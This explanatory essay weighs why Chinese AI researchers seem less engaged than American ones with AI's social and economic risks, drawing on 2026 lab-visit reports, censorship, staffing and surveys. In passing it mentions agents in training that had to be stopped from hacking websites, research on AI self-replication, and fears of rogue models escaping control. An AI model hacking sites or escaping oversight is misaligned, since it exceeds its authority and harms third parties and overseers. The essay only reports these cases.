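# How AI Researchers in Different Countries Engage with the Social Risks and Economics of AI Models

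## What visitors to AI laboratories noticed, and what has to be explained

Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide how much to engage with the models' effects on the world. Some form opinions about mass unemployment, concentrated power or the loss of human control over AI, then publish them and try to persuade governments. Others leave these matters to somebody else and keep to the technical work. In 2026 several groups of Western writers and engineers toured the Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many of them remarked on how rarely their hosts went beyond the technical work. Most of the evidence concerns China and the United States, where the strongest models come from. Researchers in Europe, Japan, India and Africa face the same choice, but far fewer people have written about how they make it.

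### Lambert's report

Nathan Lambert is an American who trains language models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In May 2026 he published *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. During 36 hours in Beijing, his group visited the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University, the delivery company Meituan, the electronics maker Xiaomi, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.ai. He had stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus just before, and went on to other cities afterwards.

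He asked researchers how they felt about the economics and the long-term social risks of models, and concluded that "far fewer Chinese researchers have sophisticated opinions and a drive to influence this". The claim combines two separate things, having a developed opinion and wanting to act on it. When he raised the economic uncertainty that AI may bring, or the moral question of how models should behave, the question tended to go unanswered, as if he had asked the wrong sort of person. He also said that Chinese researchers often shrugged at business and said it was not their problem, while in the United States everyone seemed to him obsessed with fundraising, computing power and the companies that sell training data.

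Lambert calls the difference in opinions subtle and easy to deny, and he doesn't report how many people he asked or how many had nothing to say. The business claim also seems slightly at odds with the rest of his article, which describes Chinese laboratories debating whether companies will spend on AI as they do on cloud computing, a large market in China, or as they do on software subscriptions, a tiny one. Some people at the laboratories therefore do care about the business, though presumably this is less common among those who train the models.

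### How he gathered the evidence

The group of writers and researchers, mostly American and British, spent about nine days in four cities. They visited six institutions in 36 hours, which left a few hours at most for each. In a comment under his article on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that 30% of the group spoke Mandarin. Many conversations were off the record, so readers cannot check who said what.

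In Grace Shao's interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert said that two to four communications or operations staff sat in on a typical meeting, and more at the largest companies. Some researchers also had their managers in the room. The companies had opened their doors because they wanted to look good to Western audiences. Lambert added that an American company would chaperone its visitors too. Alex Colville, who wrote about the same trip in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, was blunter, writing that the hosts were doing their best to impress, the group met only a few people at each company, and the conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions.

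A researcher who says nothing about unemployment in front of a foreign writer, a manager and a press officer may have no opinion or may be keeping one to himself. The silence is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think, but better evidence of what they will say to outsiders. An employee of one of the laboratories replied to Lambert that staff also hide things from visitors, such as rivalry between companies.

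Lambert felt the difference most clearly in long conversations with researchers who spoke excellent English, which suggests that language doesn't fully explain it. But this evidence may be weaker than it seems. Kevin Xu, who travelled with Lambert and writes the newsletter Interconnected, noted that the young researchers manage English without much struggle on technical topics. Discussing wages or moral philosophy in a second language is harder than discussing training runs.

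Age is a bigger problem for the comparison. By Lambert's account, a large share of the core contributors at Chinese laboratories are still students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who travelled with him, wrote in *Eight Days in China* that the researchers he met were about 25 on average. The visitors were therefore comparing Chinese doctoral students with older American employees. Lambert told Shao that students he works with at the Allen Institute also see their role as making the models excellent, which suggests that he could have found some of what he noticed in Beijing at home.

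Lambert bases the American half of the comparison on his career among American researchers, and he did not make a matching tour of American laboratories. The Americans whose opinions are well known are those who chose to share them publicly. Lambert says he arrived with a hunch that Chinese laboratories were culturally suited to catching up with the leaders, and that the visit crystallised it.

Lambert's observation still has value because he knows the technical work, put similar questions to people at several companies, and heard a contrast strong enough to write about. But his report cannot show how large the difference is, or how much of it comes from country rather than age, job or setting.

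### What the other travellers reported

Xu estimated that the group spoke with researchers from roughly 85% of China's leading laboratories. Under the heading "No Philosopher Kings", he reported, as Lambert had, that few of the researchers in their twenties philosophised much about the social consequences of their work. Researchers at different companies gave him the same definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks), saying that it arrives when AI can replace them. They said this with curiosity and no apparent dread. Everyone agreed that AI should not do bad things, and they thought it was the government's job to ensure this.

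White found that most of the major laboratories employed safety researchers and that their work was genuine, but it dealt with moderating content, complying with regulation and preventing misuse. He heard little of the talk about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, that he associates with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported that in eight days nobody described their work as building tools to replace colleagues. This seems at odds with Xu's account of researchers cheerfully looking forward to their own replacement. Perhaps researchers find it easier to joke about losing their own jobs than to talk about planning to replace other people.

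Colville's account contains the strongest evidence against the idea that researchers have no opinions. Technicians at Moonshot told the group that AI safety research was "overrated" and that a company so short of computing power had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. One said he worried more about the job market than about existential risk. These are opinions on long-term social risk, though they differ from those a visitor would hear in San Francisco. Whether they count against Lambert's claim depends on what he means by "sophisticated", which he does not define.

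Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, wrote in *Mandate of AI* that Lambert's observation was very accurate, but she objected to attributing it to a Chinese engineering temperament. Lambert corrected his article after publication, replacing a line about humility with one about upbringing and education. When Wang heard the same sentence about AI replacing its maker, she thought the speaker was wise enough to know what not to say in front of Westerners who might write it down, while Xu heard wonder in it. Because they were listening to the same people, more quotations of this kind will not settle which interpretation is right.

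These accounts are safer to treat as one observation with several witnesses than as independent reports, because the writers shared an itinerary and were in many of the same rooms, and Colville thanks Wang for commenting on his draft.

Accounts from separate visits carry more weight. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he reported far more work on AI safety than Western observers assume, most of it in universities, where the April group spent little of its time. A professor who has published extensively on AI safety told him that colleagues did not swap estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and wondered whether Americans really did. Labenz repeats an old line of foreign correspondents, that after a week you think you know a lot about China and after a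 year you realise you know nothing, and he warns that his sample leaned heavily towards English speakers.

In the same month Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the Asia Society, a policy organisation. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though it was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Although their itinerary was different, these visitors also found company researchers who say little about long-term risk, and other people in China who say more.

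### What the words cover

A frontier laboratory trains AI models that are at or near the strongest of the day. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among China's most notable AI companies. Of the six places Lambert saw in 36 hours, only Moonshot and Z.ai are on that list. By July 2026, Chinese models were competitive with American ones in capability and far cheaper, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

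Lambert calls the Chinese companies fast followers. Once a leader has shown that a new kind of model works, a fast follower knows what the result should look like, and it quickly reproduces and refines the model, aiming for a lower cost. DeepSeek is a fair example. According to Colville, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular.

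"Engagement" with the consequences of AI can mean any of four activities, and a person may do one without the others.

- Holding a considered view: the Moonshot technician who worried more about jobs than about extinction had one.
- Doing research on the question: Labenz lists a Chinese paper from December 2024 on whether AI systems can replicate themselves.
- Speaking about it in public: Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a government-organised conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, as RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) records.
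- Trying to influence decisions: Xu mentions Western researchers who lobby lawmakers for the policies they prefer.

Labenz's professor had published on AI safety for years but had never taken up the custom of exchanging forecasts of doom, so a visitor who judged engagement by lunchtime conversation would have missed him.

"The economics of models" also has two meanings. One is the effect of AI on jobs, wages and growth, the subject of Chen's warning. The other is the business of funding, building and selling models, including whether Chinese companies will pay for AI as they pay for cloud computing. Lambert found less interest in both, but a researcher could easily worry about one and never think about the other.

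The term "Chinese researcher" is just as loose. It may refer to where people work, where they trained or where they come from. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, runs a company in Beijing but earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (O'Brien, 2026). White found that most laboratories had a mix of people with Western degrees and people trained entirely in China, while Xu says that most of the young interns he met had never studied abroad. Here, a researcher's country is the one where they work, unless otherwise noted. Separating these meanings also helps test explanations for the reticence. If upbringing explains it, researchers who grew up in China and work in California should share it, but if the workplace or the political setting explains it, they should sound more like their American colleagues.

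### Five explanations and three questions

People who accept that there is something to explain have offered five explanations.

- A researcher's job is to build the best model, and judging its effects on society is work for other specialists.
- The Chinese political system reserves questions about the future of society for the state, which leaves ordinary researchers with little reason to form opinions on them and few ways to act on them.
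- Chinese researchers think less about a sudden leap to superhuman AI and have fewer chips than their American rivals, so they put their effort into efficiency and practical use.
- American laboratories are the exception, because they grew up alongside a community of people preoccupied with AI catastrophe and in an industry that turns scientists into celebrities.
- Chinese researchers do engage, but through universities, official bodies and Chinese-language talks that visitors to companies rarely see; Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe one such effort.

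Several of these explanations could be true together, but some predict different things. If Chinese researchers simply use other channels, surveys and publication records should show a much smaller gap than the travellers noticed. If the political system holds them back, the gap should be widest in public speech and lobbying, and narrower in anonymous answers. We therefore need evidence on whether researchers' opinions differ by country, whether their work differs, and whether the differences change how AI is governed.

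## The view that a researcher's job is to build the model

Of the five explanations, the closest to what the travellers heard is that Chinese researchers treat social questions as somebody else's work. "Their role is to build the best model," Lambert wrote in Interconnects. People who hold this view have seldom argued for it at length, but their scattered remarks, mostly from interviews with laboratory founders and staff and from readers' comments under Lambert's article, together make a respectable argument.

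### The case for leaving social questions to others

Training a language model teaches a person a lot about data, chips and algorithms, but very little about wages, law or moral philosophy. An engineer who predicts mass unemployment is therefore guessing about economics, and the public will probably give the guess too much weight because the engineer builds the technology. Someone who takes this seriously has a good reason to keep quiet. Lambert attributed this motive to the researchers in the line about humility that he later removed, writing that they "don't want to comment on issues they're not informed on".

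A reader who commented on Interconnects stated the norm explicitly, writing that Chinese people tend not to speak out boldly on subjects outside their expertise and that this is, in a way, "a humble virtue". The reader thought the tendency was natural to Chinese people but offered no evidence. The norm doesn't need to be explained by national character, since a cardiologist who declines to give opinions on monetary policy also follows it.

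In Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), Kevin Xu calls the researchers' habit of leaving AI safety to the government a "division of role mentality". He finds it Confucian in some ways but attributes it to the system the researchers live in. A doctoral student on a one-year internship has no mandate to decide how a country shares out work and income, which supports leaving such questions to the government. A defender of the division could add that people at AI companies often stand to gain from particular answers, which is a reason to prefer the answers of people who don't.

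The last argument for this view is that it helps researchers concentrate. Lambert praised the students he met for being free of "philosophical chatter that can distract scientists", and he thinks their concentration helps them build better models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a similar point about companies in a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He expected a future of "specialized division of labor", in which DeepSeek works on foundation models and other firms build the products that consumers and businesses use. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement expresses only a wish to unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity and doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity, though it would be a stretch to say that Liang advocates silence on social questions.

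This view holds up only if engineers can build a model without settling social questions along the way, and if the specialists who handle those questions can learn from the engineers what to expect. Economists cannot forecast much about jobs without some idea of what next year's models will do, and the people training those models find out first.

### How degrees, staffing and rewards could produce the habit

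Most researchers have probably never worked through that argument. Several features of Chinese laboratories could produce the same behaviour anyway.

One is education. The reader who praised modesty also wrote that most people in Chinese AI took degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that Chinese universities offer far less general education than American ones. According to this reader, students learn to care about their own field and leave social and ethical issues to experts in those areas. The comment is anonymous and gives no figures on what students study, so it is weak evidence for a claim about a whole university system. Another reader wrote that the same schooling leads China's top AI people to believe that technical means can solve every problem, and to pay less attention to rights and fair procedure. The two readers agree about the degrees but disagree about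 whether people with this training recognize the limits of their field.

The evidence on staffing is much better. Xu reports that interns, most of them doctoral students, stay for one or two years and have the same access to data and computing power as full-time employees. Laboratories told him that professors and experienced graduates were a poor source of talent because the field is too new for a track record to count for much. Supervisors are happy to send their students because universities lack the computing power to test good ideas, and the companies let students publish jointly with their universities. Liang said the makers of DeepSeek's V2 model were mostly fresh graduates, late-stage doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and that none of the team had returned from overseas. Others in China want to copy this approach. CSET's *Mu-ming Poo* reports that the scientist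 of that name wants academic scholarships that imitate DeepSeek's small teams of young researchers working largely without supervision.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues found that American laboratories asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience for technical jobs, while Chinese laboratories asked for 1.6. Campus recruitment made up nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering vacancies, partly because the government presses universities to place their graduates this way. The gap depends somewhat on how advertisements that state no number of years are counted, and leaving them out raises the Chinese average to 3.4. Advertisements describe the people a company wants to hire, who may differ from those it already employs.

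Youth could make researchers more reticent about social questions, because students have had less time to read outside the field and depend on a supervisor and a company for a degree, a publication and probably a first job. But neither Xu nor Wu and colleagues compared the social opinions of younger and older staff, so this link is an inference.

Public reward also differs between the two countries. Lambert argues that American scientists do better when they speak up for their own work, and that they can now become famous as leading AI scientists. He sees no Chinese equivalent of the long interview podcasts of Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman, though one of his readers recommended the Chinese interviewer Zhang Xiaojun as "a more intelligent Lex". Such podcasts could affect opinions directly, since a guest who expects a three-hour conversation about the future needs to have something to say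 about it. Liang thought in 2024 that Chinese attitudes to original research would change once society let the people who do it become rich and famous, which implies that it had not yet done so. His own company, DeepSeek, has sought little attention. RTHK reported that when Chen Deli gave his gloomy speech in November 2025, DeepSeek's representatives had made only one other public appearance since the company became famous that January.

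A modern language model improves through many small gains in its data, its architecture and the algorithms that train it. These gains have to fit together, so a team often shelves a clever idea that would make the whole model worse. Lambert thinks Chinese researchers accept this more readily. He had heard of American laboratories paying a top researcher to stop complaining that an idea had not made it into the final model, though he did not vouch for the story.

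Zhang Chi, who worked on mathematics at ByteDance's Seed laboratory from 2025 to 2026, gives a more detailed account in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. The language-model division had separate teams for different stages of training. Team leaders concentrated on the benchmarks (standard tests) assigned to them, and a poor score could hurt a researcher's evaluation. Once the training software existed, he said, most of the remaining work was "getting your data clean enough". He became bored and left for a post at Peking University. Researchers whose evaluations depend partly on test scores have little reason at work to ask what the finished model will do to the labour market.

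Overwork is a less convincing explanation. Xu met researchers who worked through a national holiday and says they already had too much to do. But Zhang remembers a fairly relaxed mathematics group, with a two-hour midday break for naps and about one group meeting a week.

Not every lab gives its researchers narrow tasks, either. Liang said that DeepSeek generally does not assign roles in advance and that anyone can use its computing cluster without approval. He said one of its best-known inventions, a way of cutting the memory a model needs, began with a young researcher's own interest. If narrow jobs were the main cause of reticence, DeepSeek's staff should be more forthcoming than ByteDance's. Chen works at DeepSeek, but one speaker is weak evidence that they are.

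### Dan Wang's engineers and lawyers

When Lambert pressed one researcher on philosophical questions, the researcher replied that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States. The idea comes from *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* (2025) by Dan Wang, a Canadian-born analyst who lived in China for six years. In *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an extract adapted from the book, he defines China as an "engineering state" that builds big and fast, and the United States as a "lawyerly society" that blocks whatever it can, good and bad.

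His evidence is who leads China and what the country has built. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had trained as engineers. Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering, and in 2022 he brought executives from the aerospace and weapons ministries into the Politburo. Since 1980 China has built highways twice the length of the American system and a high-speed rail network 20 times more extensive than Japan's.

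Dan Wang admires this but also argues that engineers in power treat society as a mathematical exercise. His examples are the one-child policy and the zero-Covid campaign, whose targets were "right there in the name". The one-child policy brought mass sterilisation and hastened China's demographic decline, and zero-Covid confined millions of people to their homes.

Reviewers have mostly criticized the contrast as too neat. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) calls it a false dichotomy because law is a crucial part of American capitalism, and recalls that commentators compared American lawsuits with Japanese problem-solving forty years ago. The Revolving Door Project enjoyed the book but found its explanation of the lawyerly society "paper thin" next to its portrait of China. Using the thesis to compare researchers would require an adequate account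 of both countries.

*Breakneck, a Significant, Necessary and Contradictory Book*, a review in The Wire, argues that the elegant frame of Dan Wang's book evades politics, class and state violence. Wang does write about forced sterilisation and the detention of Uighurs, so the complaint is more about the frame than about missing facts. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, in Made in China Journal, compares Wang to the American journalist Lincoln Steffens, who visited Bolshevik Russia in 1919 and declared that he had seen the future and it worked. Sisson (2026), in *How China Builds*, notes that the book mixes autobiography and travelogue with social and political observation. That mix makes it a source of good hypotheses, but the book does not measure how far an engineering education changes what people think.

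Even if Dan Wang's thesis is right, it fits AI researchers badly because it is about the people who govern. The engineers he describes decide how many children a family may have and how much a property company may borrow, rather than leaving social questions to people trained in them. He also says that no two peoples are more alike than Americans and Chinese, and that the difference lies in their political systems. The researcher who quoted him to Lambert was presumably expressing pride in building things, which is fair enough, but the quotation doesn't explain why an engineer without political power would have no opinion about unemployment.

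### Objections from Chinese readers

In a sharp reply to Lambert, a reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he had visited agreed that China's engineering culture is strong and helps with speed. But the reader doubted that it would be enough to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that this requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and thinking that draws on science, society, politics and morality, but that such perspectives are often "overwhelmed by a pure engineering mindset and also by power". The reader does not say whose power, and it could equally be managers' or officials'. Nobody can check the reader's identity, but the complaint is specific and unflattering to the claimed employer.

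If this reader is right, the division of labour fails from the start, because engineers cannot hand over all the moral questions. A team that rewards some answers over others in training is answering Lambert's question of how models should behave, whether or not anyone on the team has a view on ethics. Chinese engineers already deal with part of the problem. According to China Chatbot, one developer told the group that the main difficulty in training the company's AI agents was stopping them from hacking websites, and that the team had written its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American evaluation group. An agent that hacks websites is visibly malfunctioning, so engineers have to fix it, but they have no such fault to fix when a model that works as intended puts translators out of work.

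The reader who called modesty a virtue said that plenty of Chinese scholars write and argue about AI's ethics and economic effects, but they rarely talk to the engineers. This reader thought modesty was no longer sufficient when the technology is changing society so much, and that experts from other disciplines should have a bigger role. The reader accepted that engineers should stay specialists but objected that nobody had connected them to the other specialists. A company could meet that objection by hiring economists, but that alone would not satisfy the laboratory employee, who wanted the builders themselves to become broader people.

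In his Wuzhen speech, Chen said that technology companies would have to act as society's "defender" when AI takes over most work. Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that Chen also called on AI companies to tell the public which jobs could disappear first. To do that, a company needs someone on staff who has thought seriously about jobs.

### What specialisation leaves unexplained

American AI engineers are specialists too. A machine learning doctorate from an American university includes no more labour economics than one from Tsinghua, yet Xu describes Western researchers who discuss AI's social effects on podcasts and lobby lawmakers about them. General education may explain a little of this, but a few undergraduate courses in history or philosophy seem unlikely to lead an engineer to lobby lawmakers ten years later.

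Staffing is a better explanation, because it measurably differs between China and the United States. If youth is the main cause, today's interns should become more opinionated as they age, and American students should sound much like Chinese ones. But youth cannot be the only cause, because the Asia Society's visitors to Shanghai found laboratories treating safety as a matter of compliance, and interns do not set company policy.

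The modesty is also selective. A researcher who had thought of becoming a professor told Lambert that language models had solved education, and asked why a student would talk to him. Zhang worries that if coding agents replace his doctoral students, nobody will be left to do research when he is old. Liang remarked in passing that even the chance to drive a taxi might soon be gone. None of these people has special training in education or employment, but they offered opinions when the question touched their own lives or came up as a joke. The travellers seldom met anyone who had developed such a remark into a position and wanted others to act on it.

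A difference in expertise cannot explain that last step, since most Americans who lobby lawmakers are also amateurs at policy. Xu's explanation is that Western researchers with a strong concern have many productive ways to act on it, while ordinary researchers in China do not, "so why waste your time and energy?"

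## The view that the political system discourages opinions on society

In the first version of his Interconnects article, Lambert attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss economic upheaval, or how models should behave, to their "extreme humility". On 7 May 2026 he replaced this with the explanation that they had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should be structured and changed. In a note on the edit, he said humility might still play a part, but added that the researchers are successful in this system and "adept at navigating" it.

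People who are adept at navigating a system know what could get them into trouble, while someone who had never thought about unemployment would need no skill to avoid the subject. The corrected article therefore leaves unclear whether the silent researchers had no opinion or were withholding one.

Those who blame the political system also disagree about how it discourages researchers from speaking. Some say it makes speaking risky, while others say it makes speaking unnecessary because people expect the state to deal with any danger from AI.

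### The risks of speaking

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang, makes the fullest argument that fear keeps people quiet. Wang attributes the calm of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent". Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. The state has also censored articles urging it to allow foreign AI tools, and others warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article from March 2026, adds that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes.

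A researcher who wanted to predict mass unemployment on social media would also have to think about broader rules on speech. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against speech that, according to the Jamestown Foundation, incites extreme antagonism between groups, promotes fear and anxiety, stokes online hostility, or excessively amplifies pessimism. According to The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*, the regulator objected to ideas such as "hard work is useless", but said that real tiredness and anxiety deserve respect as long as nobody amplifies them for traffic. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) mentions a widely shared list of risky topics that included mockery of "bizarre bosses".

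The regulator was probably worried mainly about morale in a weak economy. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, reported that more than 1,200 accounts on the social network Weibo had lost access over "rumours" about the economy and government policy, and Fortune (2023) linked an earlier drive against pessimism to the slow economic recovery. A forecast that AI will eliminate office jobs could reasonably be described as "promoting fear and anxiety", but none of these reports describes the regulator using the campaign against an AI researcher.

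Yaqiu Wang thinks the heads of technology companies have learned their place from what happened to others. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. Executives of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, could not leave China while the government investigated the company's sale to Meta. Only Ma's case involved speech, and his subject was finance. The Manus case is better evidence of the state's power over people in the industry than of limits on what they may say.

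In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that new rules also allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. Some engineers have had to hand their passports to their employers, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the line between company policy and government guidance as blurred.

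These restrictions are meant to stop technology from leaking to the United States. But people who need an official's permission to attend a conference or take their children on holiday have a reason not to annoy officials. It is unclear whether this makes them quieter about AI's effect on jobs or the risk of catastrophe.

A researcher willing to take the risk of speaking out would find few organisations to work with. Yaqiu Wang writes that since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent non-governmental organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. China also doesn't permit independent trade unions. In the United States, unions, digital rights groups and parents who sue chatbot companies turn people's worries into public pressure. Chinese users can complain online, but nobody can openly organise them. Yaqiu Wang cites Afra Wang's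 view that, in this environment, companies build the technology and the state then decides what it has been built for.

### A DeepSeek researcher's essay

Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In September 2026 he published a personal essay, which ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates in part. He thinks society may drift towards one of two extremes, communism or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He began to describe how communism would raise living standards, then broke off, saying he was worried about the censors. He did describe the other extreme, in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI.

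Liu also expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would destroy his career anyway if he stopped. He says he chose DeepSeek because it gives its models away, and he compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Five days after publication, the essay was still online and DeepSeek had not asked him to take it down. Outlets including the state-owned Yicai had covered it sympathetically.

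This Chinese researcher has developed views on jobs, concentrated power and the AI business, but he censored himself on the point closest to his own country's politics. This suggests that fear affects which opinions researchers voice more than whether they have any. But he is one man, and an essay this hostile to American companies is unlikely to upset Chinese officials, while one this hostile to a Chinese ministry might have been received differently.

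### What people in China can say about AI

Fear of punishment explains silence about politics much better than silence about jobs, because state newspapers also discuss jobs. In June 2026 the official trade union newspaper warned that AI could displace 70 million jobs and called for oversight of algorithms (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that Chinese economists warn AI could worsen the country's economic imbalances. On 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries, which Farquharson considers its first unequivocal call to slow adoption. Stephen G. describes a case in which Beijing arbitrators awarded 791,815 yuan (about $114,000) to a worker whose employer eliminated the job because of AI.

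Loss of control is not a forbidden subject either. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Xi has told Communist Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", and that the government's AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

Lambert was therefore asking about matters on which a cautious researcher could have repeated an official position. Many had nothing to say, which looks more like lack of interest than fear. Censorship also doesn't easily explain their indifference to the business side, since censors are unlikely to object to a researcher following fundraising or the price of computing power.

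However, the limits on what people can say change, and a researcher in May could not have known what the State Council would say in October. The risk also depends on who is speaking and where. Yaqiu Wang accepts that worries about jobs and scams can appear in public, especially when people frame them as responsible governance. A union newspaper can raise such worries more safely than a doctoral student talking to an American newsletter writer, and DeepSeek's Chen Deli gave his gloomy speech at a government-organised conference.

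### Leaving the danger to the state

Researchers may also keep quiet because they think the authorities have AI's risks under control. Lily Kuo describes this attitude in The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Computer scientists in Silicon Valley fear an AI that nobody can stop from launching a drone war. In Beijing, she writes, the response could simply be to pull the plug, black out the internet and "haul in those responsible".

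Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Kuo's article, includes more of her interviews. One woman said the authorities can cut power to an entire city or take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, said the industry still considers AI to be at a very early stage and focuses on capabilities. Many in Chinese technology circles dismiss American warnings as "fear marketing" meant to hold back competitors.

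The remark about cutting the power explains well why officials might feel safe, but it would only work if they could reach the machines running the rogue system, which is doubtful for a model that anyone in the world can download. Kuo also heard a cultural explanation from the head of AI safety at Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, who said that Chinese culture regards technology as a companion because it sees both people and technology as part of nature. This explanation is difficult to test, and Liu's essay has little to do with companionship.

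The Times's March article contains more direct evidence of trust. Some Chinese parents told its reporters that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. The government gives people visible reasons for this confidence. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a single campaign removed more than 5.61 million items and took action against over 49,000 accounts. It targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, the impersonation of real people and harm to minors. But a regulator that is good at deleting fake videos may still have no answer to mass unemployment. The deletion doesn't always work, either. A Chinese feminist group found tutorials for making sexual deepfakes circulating openly and failed to get the images removed.

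Kevin Xu heard the view that preventing harm is the government's job. This fits trust in the state better than fear of it, but someone who is afraid of the state could say the same thing to a visitor just as cheerfully.

### What surveys of the public can tell us

The usual evidence for Chinese confidence in AI is a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, which both The Star and Yaqiu Wang cite. In China, 69% of respondents said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Respondents who think the risks are enormous could still give this answer if they think the benefits are larger.

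GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* is more useful here because it reports results for the researchers' own generation. In July and August 2025, the polling company ran a representative online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets. It asked how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were, on a four-point scale from "very serious" to "not at all serious". Among Generation Z, 40% of Americans chose "very serious", compared with 13% of Chinese respondents.

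But the figure was also 13% in Italy and 12% in Japan, where people can criticise their governments freely, while India matched the United States at 40%. Low concern can evidently occur without censorship. Its causes may still differ between countries, and some Chinese respondents may answer cautiously even in a survey.

Chinese respondents are gloomier when surveys ask about work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a September 2025 survey by the research institute of the technology company Tencent, in which nearly 80% of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. In a People's Daily survey the same year, about 72% of young people worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", though that wording would also include people who were only worried about finding a good job. ChinaTalk estimates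 that 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, against 47% of Americans, which may help explain why the general public is calmer than young office workers.

None of this settles what AI researchers think. They are too few to show up in a national sample, they chose to work on the technology, and they know more than the public about what it will soon do. They also get their news from different sources. The young researchers Xu met are constantly on X, he writes in Interconnected, so they can follow the American debate as it happens. Optimism is also different from having no opinion, since an optimistic researcher may have thought hard about jobs. Researchers who are frightened may never have tried to influence anybody.

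### Telling a missing opinion from a withheld one

Outsiders cannot easily tell why a researcher is silent. Alex Colville came closest to seeing someone drop an opinion, in an exchange he recounts in China Chatbot. A respected Chinese policy expert told his group that safety researchers were concerned because any ordinary individual could now drive progress in frontier models. When Colville asked whether the expert was concerned about open-source AI, the expert paused briefly, said no, and added that it helps poorer countries develop, which is the official position.

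Lambert instead met "a simple confusion", as though his question did not make sense to the researcher. Confusion is probably harder to fake than a stock answer, so this is some evidence that researchers lack opinions rather than hide them. But a person can also look puzzled while working out what is safe to say, and Lambert was judging by the manner of someone speaking a second language.

Private conversations would help test this view. Colville heard more outside the conference rooms, including worries about what would happen if bad actors got hold of a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. His group's meeting with Moonshot, whose technicians called safety research "overrated", was strikingly informal. Anonymous surveys would be better, because researchers could answer without a manager or press officer present.

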